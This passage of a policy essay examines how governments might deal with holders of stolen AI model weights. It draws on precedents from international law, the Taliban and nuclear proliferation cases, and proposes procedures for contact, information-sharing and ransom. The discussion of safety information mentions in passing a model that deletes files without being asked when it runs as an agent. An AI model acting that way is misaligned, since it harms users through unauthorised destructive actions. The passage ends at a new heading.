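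States could keep their embassies in South Africa itself, but had to make clear that this did not imply that they recognised its authority over Namibia. This requirement served the same purpose as a non-prejudice clause.

The court held that South Africa's official acts in Namibia were invalid, but it made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would only hurt the inhabitants. Innocent people may also depend on a stolen model. If a hospital has used one for its records, a government can treat those records as valid and help the hospital move them to a lawful system, while still denying that the supplier had any right to the weights.

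The opinion also supports imposing duties on holders. The court held that a state's liability for what happens in a territory depends on "physical control" of the territory, whether or not the state has valid title. The US Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *James* to hold that an embezzler owed tax on money that wasn't his.

### Common Article 3

The best model for a non-prejudice clause is the last sentence of Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The article sets minimum rules for armed conflicts within a country, such as humane treatment of prisoners, and encourages the parties to agree to apply more of the conventions' rules. Governments feared that these provisions would make rebels look like a lawful enemy, so the article ends by stating that applying them "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict".

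Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions says that applying it does not affect the legal status of the parties to a conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in its 1952 commentary that states would never have adopted the article without this sentence. A government can follow the rules, sign an agreement with rebels about prisoners and still prosecute them for rebellion. Governments still worry, though, that applying the article will make rebels look legitimate. Britain never accepted that the violence in Northern Ireland was an armed conflict, partly because doing so would have given the IRA legitimacy.

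| Rule | What it covers | Force in a case of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit recognition requires intention | Dealings with new states and governments | A model, unless the holder is itself an unrecognised government |
| Article 41 | Serious breaches of peremptory norms | Doesn't cover ordinary theft |
| Namibia opinion | South Africa's presence in Namibia | A model, especially its exception for inhabitants |
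| Common Article 3 | Armed conflict within a country | A model for the wording of a clause |
| Sanctions and criminal law | Anyone within the country's jurisdiction | Binding, so a private go-between may need a licence |

### Geneva Call and armed groups

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, has used the sentence from Common Article 3 in agreements with armed groups. Only states can join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so Geneva Call offers armed groups a "Deed of Commitment" instead. The deed states that it doesn't affect the group's legal status and refers to Common Article 3. A group that signs promises to stop using mines, destroy its stocks and allow inspections, and accepts that Geneva Call may publicise any breach. Later deeds cover matters such as child soldiers and sexual violence.

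Around fifty groups have signed the mine deed, and by Geneva Call's own count they have destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines. Destroying them is an achievement, but groups with little use for mines gave up the least by signing, so the deed has had less effect than the number of signatures suggests.

The signatories gained little formal status. The Kurdish group PKK signed in 2006 and stayed on the American and European terrorist lists. Sudan's southern rebels signed in 2001 and later governed an independent South Sudan, but that was the result of a peace agreement and a referendum. Groups did get a ceremony in Geneva's town hall, with the canton's government as custodian of the document. That was enough for Turkey to protest about the PKK's signature.

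A technical institute could offer a similar deed, in which the holder would promise to keep the weights offline, share them with nobody and admit inspectors. Inspectors could verify much less about weights than about mines, so the deed would work best for conduct that outsiders can see, such as closing a public service.

### The Taliban after 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many of its leaders were under sanctions, and 24 million Afghans were soon short of food. Aid organisations hesitated to work in ministries run by people under sanctions. On 22 December the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2615, which declared that humanitarian aid to Afghanistan didn't violate the sanctions (UN, 2021).

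The exemption had limits. According to the UN (2021) account of the meeting, the American delegate called it "not a blank check for any organization", and the Council strongly encouraged aid providers to use reasonable efforts to keep benefits from reaching listed people. The Council also asked providers for information on their work and arranged to review the exemption's implementation after a year. France stressed that the Taliban shouldn't get direct financial support. China had objected to a time limit and to heavy reporting duties.

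The US Treasury issued general licences for the same purpose. One from February 2022 allowed most transactions with Afghanistan's governing institutions, including payments of taxes and fees, but kept restrictions on transfers to sanctioned people. *How The World Should Approach Taliban Ties* (Al-Aqidi, 2026) cites a federal audit which found that organisations doing US-funded work had paid Taliban-controlled authorities at least $10.9 million in taxes, utility bills and other charges. That is a small sum for a government, but it shows how practical dealings tend to benefit whoever is in control.

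Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025, and by late November 2026 no other country had done so. The Taliban doesn't have Afghanistan's seat at the UN, and banking restrictions still hinder foreign investment, as Cooperativa's *Diplomacia de la resignación o cómo el mundo aceptó la teocracia talibana* (2026) reports.

The Taliban has gained considerable official standing short of recognition. Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted its ambassadors, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia, over inclusivity* (2026). In June 2026 a Taliban delegation went to Brussels to discuss the return of Afghan migrants with the EU and 15 of its member states. The EU limited the talks to practical matters and kept them separate from the question of recognition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic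 ties* (2026) reports that in the same month India's UN envoy called for the sanctions to be reassessed.

Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) reports that Afghan officials often publish photographs of visiting envoys. Infobae's *El conflicto con Pakistán empaña un año de consolidación internacional del régimen* (2026) treats the Brussels visit as confirmation that the world accepts the Taliban as Afghanistan's only authority, recognised or not. Pakistani experts think these improved relations have made the Taliban bolder, but they are hardly neutral, since Pakistan bombed Kabul in February 2026.

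The Taliban has barely changed the policies that isolated it, and girls still can't attend secondary school. Governments reserved formal recognition as a reward for reform, but they gave the Taliban much of what it wanted without recognising it, because they needed its help with migration, security and trade.

The comparison with a holder is limited because a holder governs no one. Foreign governments could hardly feed Afghans without dealing with whoever ran the country. With a holder, officials can usually wait or refuse, and they have a much better chance of keeping contact narrow. The risk would be greatest if a holder had something the government wanted, such as a cheap model that government agencies had started to use.

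### Whether contact itself legitimises

Opponents of contact can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which an American group wanted to teach the PKK to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the UN. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to a designated terrorist organisation, and the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ban could cover this training.

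The majority gave two main reasons. Peaceful help can free up a group's resources for violence, and it can lend the group legitimacy that helps it recruit members and raise money. Both reasons could apply to a holder. A company that gets free security advice can spend the savings on chips, and it can tell investors that the government is working with it.

The ruling gives only limited support to a ban on official contact. It concerned private citizens, and the majority largely deferred to the government's view of the danger instead of requiring evidence that such training had led to attacks. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that almost any association with a group may help to legitimise it, so the legitimacy argument has no obvious limit. It would, for example, have ruled out Geneva Call's request that the PKK give up mines.

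In a 2008 article in *Security Dialogue*, Harmonie Toros, a scholar of terrorism, accepted that talks with terrorists can confer legitimacy on them, but argued that this can be an advantage. If a group wants to be accepted, a government can use acceptance to draw it towards non-violent politics. She also challenged the claim that modern groups are too complex to negotiate with, arguing that a group with many parts offers more people to approach. Supporters of talks usually cite Northern Ireland, where republican leaders gained standing as the IRA gave up violence.

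Her argument applies well to a company that holds stolen weights and wants to be respectable. Officials can approach its investors, engineers and suppliers separately, and the company may give up the model to save the rest of its business. The argument hardly applies to an extortion group, which wants money and would mostly use official attention to show that its threat was working. It partly applies to an insider with a grievance.

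The record suggests that contact carries some risk but doesn't justify a total ban. The armed groups that signed Geneva Call's narrow commitments gained little standing, while the Taliban gained much more through frequent, public dealings with governments that wanted something from it. These groups differ too much for a proper comparison, but their experience suggests that officials should worry less about whether to send a letter and more about the dealings that follow.

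### A procedure for contact

The steps below draw on the older cases and suit private holders best, since a foreign state needs diplomatic channels.

Before anyone writes to the holder, an official should write down which harm the contact is meant to reduce and how the government will know whether it has worked. Usable aims include getting the files off an internet-connected server by Friday, learning who sold the copy, or closing a service that answers questions about weapons, but not "building a relationship". The official should also ask whether the government can achieve the aim without the holder. If the police can seize the only known server, a letter would just give the holder time to make another copy.

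The government's representative should be senior enough to be believed but not so senior that the meeting becomes news. A police officer or a specialist from the national cybersecurity agency is better than a minister. Staff who register or license AI models should stay away, because their presence suggests that the government might grant permission. A trusted private intermediary can keep the government at a distance, as Geneva Call does for states. If the holder is under sanctions, the intermediary may need written authorisation. The Afghan case suggests that without such authorisation, cautious organisations will refuse to help even when the law might allow it.

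Officials should limit the talks to a few subjects, which might include where the files are, who can reach them, whether anyone has copied them and what dangerous uses the holder has seen. They should not discuss a licence, the price of the weights or any criminal charges. Whether to pay is a separate decision with its own rules.

The government should include a non-prejudice clause in its first message, before the holder can describe the contact in its own terms. It could read:

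> This letter concerns only the security of the files listed in the annex. Neither this letter nor any talks that follow give you a right to possess, use, copy or transfer those files, or any licence, registration or official standing. This letter does not limit the rights of the developer or anyone else, or any investigation, prosecution, sanction or lawsuit. You must not present these talks as approval.

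The letter's second sentence covers a legal right to the weights and official standing. The last is meant to keep customers from mistaking the talks for an endorsement. This is harder, because a holder can still publish the letter without that sentence, so the government should have its own short statement ready.

Safety instructions can undermine a clause saying that the government does not recognise the holder's claim. If an official writes "please keep the weights on an offline disk", the holder might later argue in court that the government had agreed to let it keep them. It is safer to write that the holder must stop using the weights and must keep any copy it still controls offline.

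To keep prosecution possible, officials who talk to the holder should have no power to promise anything about charges, and should say so. They should keep a full record, since a defendant may claim that an official told him his conduct was lawful. Under US evidence rules, statements made in settlement talks are usually inadmissible on the disputed claim, but prosecutors can use them in a criminal case if the talks were with a public office exercising its enforcement powers. A holder may therefore refuse to name its seller without a written promise limiting how prosecutors use what it says, which only a prosecutor should give.

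Long talks can also cause the developer to miss its deadline to sue. Under the American trade-secret statute, the developer generally has three years from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it, and the holder's continued use doesn't restart that period. If the talks drag on, the developer should sue before the deadline or get the holder to sign an agreement that pauses the three-year period.

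Finally, officials should decide at the start what will end the contact. Good grounds include a missed deadline, a false answer, a new copy appearing elsewhere, or the holder using the talks in its advertising. Officials should also set an end date and require senior approval for any extension. Two weeks is more suitable than the year the Security Council gave itself to review its Afghan exemption, because a file can spread in an afternoon. Officials should have a consequence ready for when the contact ends, such as notices to the holder's hosts.

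### Whether to share safety information

A developer knows things about its model that a holder doesn't. The developer may have found that the model gives accurate answers about a certain toxin, or that it deletes files without being asked when it runs as an agent. Without this knowledge and the developer's filters, a holder may hurt people by accident.

The obvious reason to tell a holder about a fault is that it could harm members of the public, who didn't steal anything. A government that knew about the fault and let people come to harm to avoid helping a thief would be hard to defend. The Namibia exception supports sharing, since the court refused to make inhabitants suffer for South Africa's wrongdoing.

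The argument against sharing safety information is that much of it also makes the model more useful. A good filter lets a holder sell to schools and banks. Instructions for stopping the model from crashing in long tasks help it finish those tasks. Anyone with a description of the prompts that produce dangerous answers can use it to get those answers. Any accurate detail also confirms that the holder has the real model, which raises the price of the weights. Sharing could therefore strengthen the holder's position without recognising its claim, so Article 41's separate rule on assistance is a better guide here than the rule on recognition.

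| Information | Help to the holder | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the model is dangerous in a certain use, without the method | Little | Share |
| Basic advice on keeping the files offline and encrypted | Little, since such advice is public | Share |
| Prompts that defeat the model's refusals | High, and useful for attacks | Withhold |
| The developer's filters and monitoring tools | High, since they make the model easier to sell | Withhold |
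| Fixes that make the model more reliable | High | Withhold |

Before giving a holder information, a government should consider whether it would be willing to publish it, since information that is too dangerous to publish is usually too dangerous to give to a holder. If the government is willing to publish, it can issue a general notice to reach every holder and customer without contacting any of them. A notice confirms the leak, however, so a private message is better while few people know about it.

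Withholding the filters has a downside. If a holder already serves a million people and no authority can shut it down, giving it a filter that blocks requests for weapons might prevent more harm than it causes. Even then, officials should first try to move the customers to a lawful service. A government with no other option could have an outside body run the filter on that body's own servers, so that the government could withdraw it later. The United States faced a similar problem when it helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons.

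The developer also has a say, because the information is often its trade secret. It may not want to help a competitor that stole from it. A government can avoid most of this conflict by asking the developer to supply a short warning it is willing to release.

### When contact does more harm than good

Contact with a holder can reduce the harm from one stolen copy but still be a mistake if it encourages enough new thefts. A simple calculation shows how many new thefts would outweigh that benefit.

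Let H be the expected harm to the public from a stolen copy if nobody talks to the holder, r the share of that harm that contact prevents, and D the developer's loss from a theft. Contact causes n extra thefts on average. The developer's loss in the present case has already happened, so contact is worthwhile if:

r × H > n × (H + D)

The break-even number of extra thefts is therefore:

n = (r × H) / (H + D)

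Suppose a company has knowingly bought a stolen model. Without contact, there is a 10% chance that it causes $2 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $200 million. Talks would prevent 30% of that, or $60 million. But each new theft would cost the developer $100 million and add another $200 million in expected harm, for a total of $300 million. Talking would therefore be worse than not talking if it led to more than one extra theft for every five contacts (60/300). The limit would rise to one in four if officials also talked to the new thieves and reduced the expected harm from them by 30%.

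The result varies a lot with the type of holder. These figures are invented, and only r changes between the rows.

| Holder | Share of harm prevented | Break-even number of extra thefts per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith acquirer | 80% | 0.53, or about one for every two contacts |
| Company that knowingly bought a copy | 30% | 0.20, or one for every five |
| Extortion group | 5% | 0.03, or one for every thirty |

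Talking to extortion groups probably leads to more thefts than talking to good-faith acquirers, because extortion groups steal in order to bargain and good-faith acquirers don't steal. Governments can therefore easily justify contact with good-faith acquirers, but they need an unusually good reason to talk to extortionists, such as a real chance of finding the files.

Keeping the talks secret has a large effect on the result for the company. If 40 groups are capable of stealing a frontier model and all of them hear about the talks, each needs to become only half a percentage point more likely to succeed to produce 0.2 extra thefts. An increase that small could easily occur, and nobody could measure it. If only four groups hear about the talks, each would have to become five points more likely to succeed to produce the same number. But legislators can't check talks they don't know about, so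 a confidential report to an oversight committee is a reasonable compromise.

High stakes favour contact only if this holder is more dangerous than the thieves who might follow, for example because it is about to publish the weights or has customers already using the model to plan attacks. In the formula, each extra theft carries the same risk of disaster, so higher stakes also increase the expected harm from later thefts. If H were ten times larger, at $2 billion, the break-even number for the company would rise only from 0.20 to 0.29, and it could never exceed 0.30, the share of harm that contact prevents.

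## What nuclear cases show about dealing with unaccepted holders

For more than fifty years, governments have had to deal with states and authorities whose nuclear weapons or official standing they don't accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a country's nuclear material with its records to check that none has gone into weapons.

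Taiwan, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Libya all fell outside this arrangement in some way. In each case, an authority wanted something from a party whose position it rejected, as a government would from a holder of stolen weights. Nobody is publicly known to have tried any of these arrangements on model weights.

### Taiwan

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The IAEA's board followed on 9 December with a resolution proposed by Romania. Three days earlier, the IAEA had signed a new safeguards agreement with Taipei and Washington.

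The agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), applies to a list of material, equipment and facilities that Taiwan promised not to use for any military purpose. The United States, which had supplied much of what was listed, suspended its own right to inspect these items while the Agency inspected them. If the Agency became unable to inspect, the items would come off the list and the American rights would revive. The United States would therefore have a right to inspect even if relations between the Agency and Taipei broke down.

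Popescu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu* that the Agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, felt obliged to inspect unless the Agency's governing bodies cancelled the agreements. Aninoiu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that the Agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while giving Beijing all the details. An inspection took place in October 1972. That November, Aninoiu reported that Beijing had told Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, that it rejected any contact between the Agency and Taiwan.

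The IAEA had a strong reason to continue. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (1972) records a fear that the Canadian reactor would soon let Taiwan produce up to 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

The Agency still carries out inspections in Taiwan and deals with Taiwan's status in footnotes. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds in a note, "And Taiwan, China". The next note, a non-prejudice clause, states that the report's wording and numbers imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. According to *IAEA*, by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan accepted the Agency's stricter inspection measures in 1998 through an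 exchange of letters.

Inspection didn't stop Taiwan from cheating. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how Washington confronted Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over secret work that could have led to a bomb. In 1977 someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official that the safeguards didn't cover an exit from the reactor's fuel pond. Taiwan then accepted American demands to suspend operation of the reactor and close a laboratory that could extract plutonium. The United States still sent a team to inspect Taiwan's sites in May 1979, after moving its diplomatic relations to Beijing that January. In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, apparently a CIA source, disappeared while on holiday. American officials soon found another plutonium facility at the institute, and Washington made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down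 the reactor.

### North Korea

North Korea was a recognised state and a UN member when it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994. The United States wanted to stop it from making more plutonium. According to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out much of the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium, and two larger reactors under construction.

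In return, the United States agreed to take the lead in arranging two 1,000-megawatt reactors of a type less useful for weapons, and to move step by step towards normal relations (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*). North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. In *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors. He addressed Kim Jong Il as "Excellency", although the two countries had no diplomatic relations.

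The United States put stopping North Korea's future plutonium production ahead of accounting for past production. According to Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America*, North Korea didn't have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The United States accepted that, until then, inspectors couldn't establish how much plutonium the North had already made.

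The freeze lasted about eight years. The two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never completed either. But in 2002 American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in October 2006. The spent fuel from the frozen reactor had stayed in the country, so North Korea could extract the plutonium quickly once the inspectors had gone.

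After the test, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which states that North Korea cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Governments kept negotiating. Six-country talks led to another temporary shutdown in 2007, and Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019. In January 2025 Trump called Kim "a nuclear power", which is close to how North Korea wants others to describe it, though it isn't legal recognition. In its safeguards statement for 2020, the IAEA reported that it had carried out no safeguards in North Korea and could draw no conclusion.

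### India

India never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it tested its first nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This case resembles an unauthorised transfer of weights more than a theft, because India had the reactor lawfully and misused it. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country, other than the five whose nuclear weapons the NPT accepts, unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

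In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the exception by consensus, working from an American draft. India opened its civil sites to inspection, promised to follow the group's export rules and continued its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and its military sites. Of the 22 power reactors it had or was building, it put 14 under safeguards.

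The waiver contains its own non-prejudice clause. The Nuclear Suppliers Group based the new policy on India's commitments "without prejudice to national positions thereon", so a member could approve the trade without endorsing India's nuclear record. The clause didn't stop India from describing the decision as it liked. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, issued the same day, Singh (2008) called the decision "a recognition of India’s impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and of its status as a state with advanced nuclear technology.

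Critics thought the group had rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argued that the waiver violated the NPT's rules and accused the United States of pressuring six governments that had openly opposed it. Supporters could answer that inspectors gained access to sites they hadn't been able to enter. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the waiver doesn't directly mention future Indian tests, so the group left open what it would do if India resumed testing.

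### Pakistan

Of the five cases, Pakistan's began most like a theft of model weights. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium company Urenco and took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges back to Pakistan. Pakistan, which also stayed outside the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States aimed to keep terrorists away from those weapons. By 2007 it had set aside more than $100 million for this, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The work included advice on preventing unauthorised or accidental use, and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

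The NPT limited this help. The five accepted nuclear powers promise not to assist any other state in making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counts as one of those other states however many weapons it has. Supplying guards, fences and detectors is fairly easy to defend under this rule, but helping with the weapons themselves is harder to defend. American officials reportedly decided against sharing permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a weapon from firing without a code. Pakistani officers reportedly suspected that American locks would contain a hidden off switch. They also restricted access to their most sensitive sites, so the Americans couldn't fully check how Pakistan used the equipment they did supply.

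Cooperation also made it harder to press Pakistan on other matters. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When his network came to light in 2003 and 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Bush administration had largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officials question him. The administration needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and in 2003 it had offered $3 billion in aid only months after imposing sanctions on Khan's former laboratory. An official quoted by the Arms Control Association (2003) said the aid depended on progress against proliferation but would not call this a condition.

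Pakistan received money and equipment but no waiver like India's. American newspapers reported in 2015 that officials were exploring a civil nuclear deal that might limit Pakistan's warheads, and Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that "no deal" was under discussion, according to the Hudson Institute's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Pakistan*. No theft of a Pakistani weapon is publicly known. American help may have contributed to that, but Pakistan's army had strong reasons of its own to guard the weapons.

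### Libya

Libya belonged to the NPT and broke it by buying equipment from Khan's network. From 2002 it sent messages to Washington about improving relations. The Americans replied that Libya would have to settle the Lockerbie airliner bombing and verifiably give up its banned weapons, according to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of NBC weapons and missiles*. Muammar Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up the weapons and allow this to be verified.

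The removal was quick. In January 2004 American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and more than 1,000 other centrifuge and missile parts followed in March. The IAEA and the United States had disagreed about who should be in charge. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*, they divided the work, with the IAEA making an inventory of the sensitive items and supervising while the United States removed them.

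Libya gained a lot by giving up its nuclear programme. In September 2004 the United States restored air links and gave it access to $1.3 billion in frozen money, according to Fox News' *Libya Returning Weapons-Grade Uranium to Russia*. The two countries restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya gave up less than it seemed to, because the programme was at an early stage. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, had a "gut feeling" that Libya was three to seven years from a bomb.

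In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that the disarmament deal was a trick to leave Libya defenceless. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials angrily rejected it. Libya's fate probably hardened North Korea's position, but it can't explain why North Korea built a bomb in the first place, because the country had tested one five years before Gaddafi fell.

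| Case | Authority's aim | Form of dealing | Recognition withheld | Holder's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No military use of nuclear material | IAEA inspections; American visits and warnings | Standing as a state | Civil nuclear trade | Weapons research shut down in 1988 after repeated cheating |
| North Korea | A stop to plutonium production, later disarmament | Freeze in return for oil and reactors; later summits | Status as a nuclear-weapon state | Fuel oil; meetings with a US president | Eight-year freeze, then a nuclear arsenal |
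| India | Inspection of civil sites; restraint in exports and testing | Waiver from supplier countries | Status as a nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear trade; an end to isolation | Acceptance in practice, with its weapons kept |
| Pakistan | Protection of weapons from theft and accident | Quiet security aid | Status as a nuclear-weapon state; a waiver like India's | Equipment and money | No known theft of a weapon; no American access to Khan |
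| Libya | Removal of the whole programme | Secret talks, then supervised removal | Any right to the weapons programme | Sanctions relief; diplomatic relations | Programme removed; government overthrown in 2011 |

### Inspection can go ahead without recognition

Inspectors stayed in Taiwan after it lost recognition, but North Korea expelled them even though it was a recognised state, so recognition does not decide whether inspectors get in. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and reactor fuel. Burr reports that Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". North Korea did not depend to a comparable degree on the countries that wanted to inspect it.

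The same is probably true of holders of stolen or leaked weights. A company that depends on foreign customers and rented chips may admit an inspector even if no government offers it official standing, while an extortion group or an intelligence service has little reason to do so.

Timing also helped in Taiwan, because the Agency could argue that it was applying an agreement signed before the break rather than making a new one with an authority it no longer accepted. Governments could copy this where a developer lawfully places its weights in another country. Before the files leave, the two governments and the developer could agree that inspection rights will continue if the host breaks its contract or changes hands, and that another named party will take over if the usual inspector can't get in. These terms would cover unauthorised transfers, but not theft by an unknown hacker.

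### A holder that waits may be accepted

India received its waiver 34 years after its first nuclear test and ten years after its second round of tests, without giving up a single weapon. A holder of stolen weights could conclude that it should refuse every demand until governments get used to its having them.

Waiting wasn't enough by itself, though. By late 2026 Pakistan had waited 28 years since its first tests and North Korea 20, and neither had anything like India's waiver. India had a large market for reactors, a much better record than Pakistan's on controlling nuclear exports, and value to Washington as a counterweight to China. It got the waiver when the United States, the most powerful supplier, wanted it to. If the countries that make advanced chips agreed not to supply holders of stolen weights, their agreement would face the same pressure. A holder with a product that an important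 government wanted could win an exception while weaker holders were still refused.

A stolen model also loses value much faster than a bomb. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, a holder that waited three years for permission would probably get it for an obsolete model. The developer might then license the model for a low fee, because it would have little left to protect. The holder could still gain from the wait if it used the time to build a customer base and a reputation with the stolen model. A government worried about this should look at what the holder earned from the copy, as well as whether the holder still uses it.

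Governments could weaken the incentive to hold out for permission by attaching conditions to it. India's waiver depended on commitments about its future conduct and required no compensation for its past conduct. For stolen weights, officials could require that any later permission leave the developer's claim for damages intact, and could refuse permission to anyone who had passed the weights on. A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology are one reason Pakistan's request would have been much harder to grant than India's.

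### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can count nuclear material because it is scarce, heavy and hard to make. They weigh it, seal containers and leave cameras running, so they may be able to detect that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing. When Libya's uranium was flown to Russia, it was no longer in Libya. Model weights can be copied without anything going missing, so even a perfect inventory of one server can't show whether there is a copy on a disk in the next building.

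Nuclear inspectors also have more time than inspectors of model weights would. To plan its inspections, the IAEA estimates how long a country would need to complete each route to weapons material, and it counts two years or less as "near term". A 750-gigabyte model, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.4, can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 100 minutes. The transfer could be over before an inspector noticed and reported anything odd.

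The 1994 deal with North Korea is a particularly poor model for dealing with holders of stolen or leaked weights. Its main benefit was to stop North Korea from producing more plutonium while leaving the existing stock to be dealt with later. A holder of weights doesn't need to produce anything more, since a single copy can be used and duplicated, so officials have to address the copies it already has.

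The removal of Libya's centrifuges is also a poor model for dealing with model weights. Once the centrifuges were in Tennessee, Gaddafi couldn't reverse his decision without buying new ones. A holder of weights that distrusts a bargain can hand over its servers and keep a hidden copy. The fear that Libya's example created would harm negotiations over weights even more, because a holder could act on it with almost no effort or expense.

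The theft of nuclear *designs* is a closer comparison. Investigators of Khan's network found plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with him. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007 but later disclosed that copies of many of them had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Governments can lose track of copies even in their own offices, so they can hardly be sure that a thief has destroyed every copy.

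Stolen weights take much less work to use than a stolen nuclear design. Pakistan needed years, factories and a hidden network of suppliers to turn Khan's drawings into enriched uranium, and Libya bought much of the equipment without ever getting a working plant. Intelligence agencies could detect those purchases. Weights are a finished product, so a skilled team can run them within days on hardware already on the market.

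### What can still be controlled

A holder still needs computing power, and large amounts of it are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) applies the nuclear comparison mainly to chips and recommends that governments track them much as they track weapons material. It treats weights as information to be guarded against theft. This division is sensible because chips, like plutonium, can be counted and sealed.

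Chip controls work only against large users. The eight-chip server that a small holder needs draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. A cluster of 10,000 such chips draws more than 12 megawatts before cooling and needs a substantial building and a large grid connection. Inspectors could find the cluster and check who was using it, but they couldn't search every office that might contain a single server. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a holder uses a stolen model, but they can't establish that nobody has a copy.

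A freeze is more useful for weights than the North Korean case suggests, provided officials can observe the use they want to stop. If a holder's copy gives it a lead of less than a year, closing its public service and keeping the copy offline for six months uses up more than half of that lead. A freeze can therefore be useful even if it is temporary and doesn't end in a settlement. Because a holder can restart a model in minutes, someone must be able to detect a breach quickly, such as the cloud company that supplied the chips.

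The Pakistani case supports giving a holder basic advice on guarding the files. No treaty like the NPT separates such advice from help that improves the model, so officials would have to draw that line themselves. They should also expect that helping the holder will leave them less free to criticise it, as happened in the Khan case. As a safeguard, governments could assign the security advice and the investigation to different officials, and tell the holder from the start that the advice will continue only while the holder answers questions about where the copy came from.

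Informants mattered in Taiwan because inspectors could check only what they knew about or happened to find. They would matter even more for weights, because a hidden copy leaves little physical trace. An engineer who knows the company kept a second disk can be more useful to officials than a month of searches. Rewarding and protecting informants is probably a better use of money than elaborate inspections of the servers a holder chooses to declare.

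Khan's case is also a warning about waiting too long to act. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had held off arresting Khan in the 1970s because the CIA wanted to watch him and learn more. If that is true, watching Khan gave the agencies intelligence but also let Pakistan get the designs. Police who discover an insider copying weights also have to choose between arresting the person and watching to learn more, but they may have only hours to decide.

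## Answering a demand for ransom

Extortion groups set deadlines, so a government that learns of a ransom demand may have only days to decide how to respond. The closest known case at an AI developer came in May 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP offered about 450 code repositories from the French company Mistral for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group wanted a single buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the group said it would delete the files if Mistral paid.

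TeamPCP advertised about five gigabytes of source code, some of it for training models, but didn't mention weights in the reported offer. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the files didn't come from its core repositories. No ransom demand over a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so the rules and evidence below come from ransomware and kidnapping.

### What a payment buys

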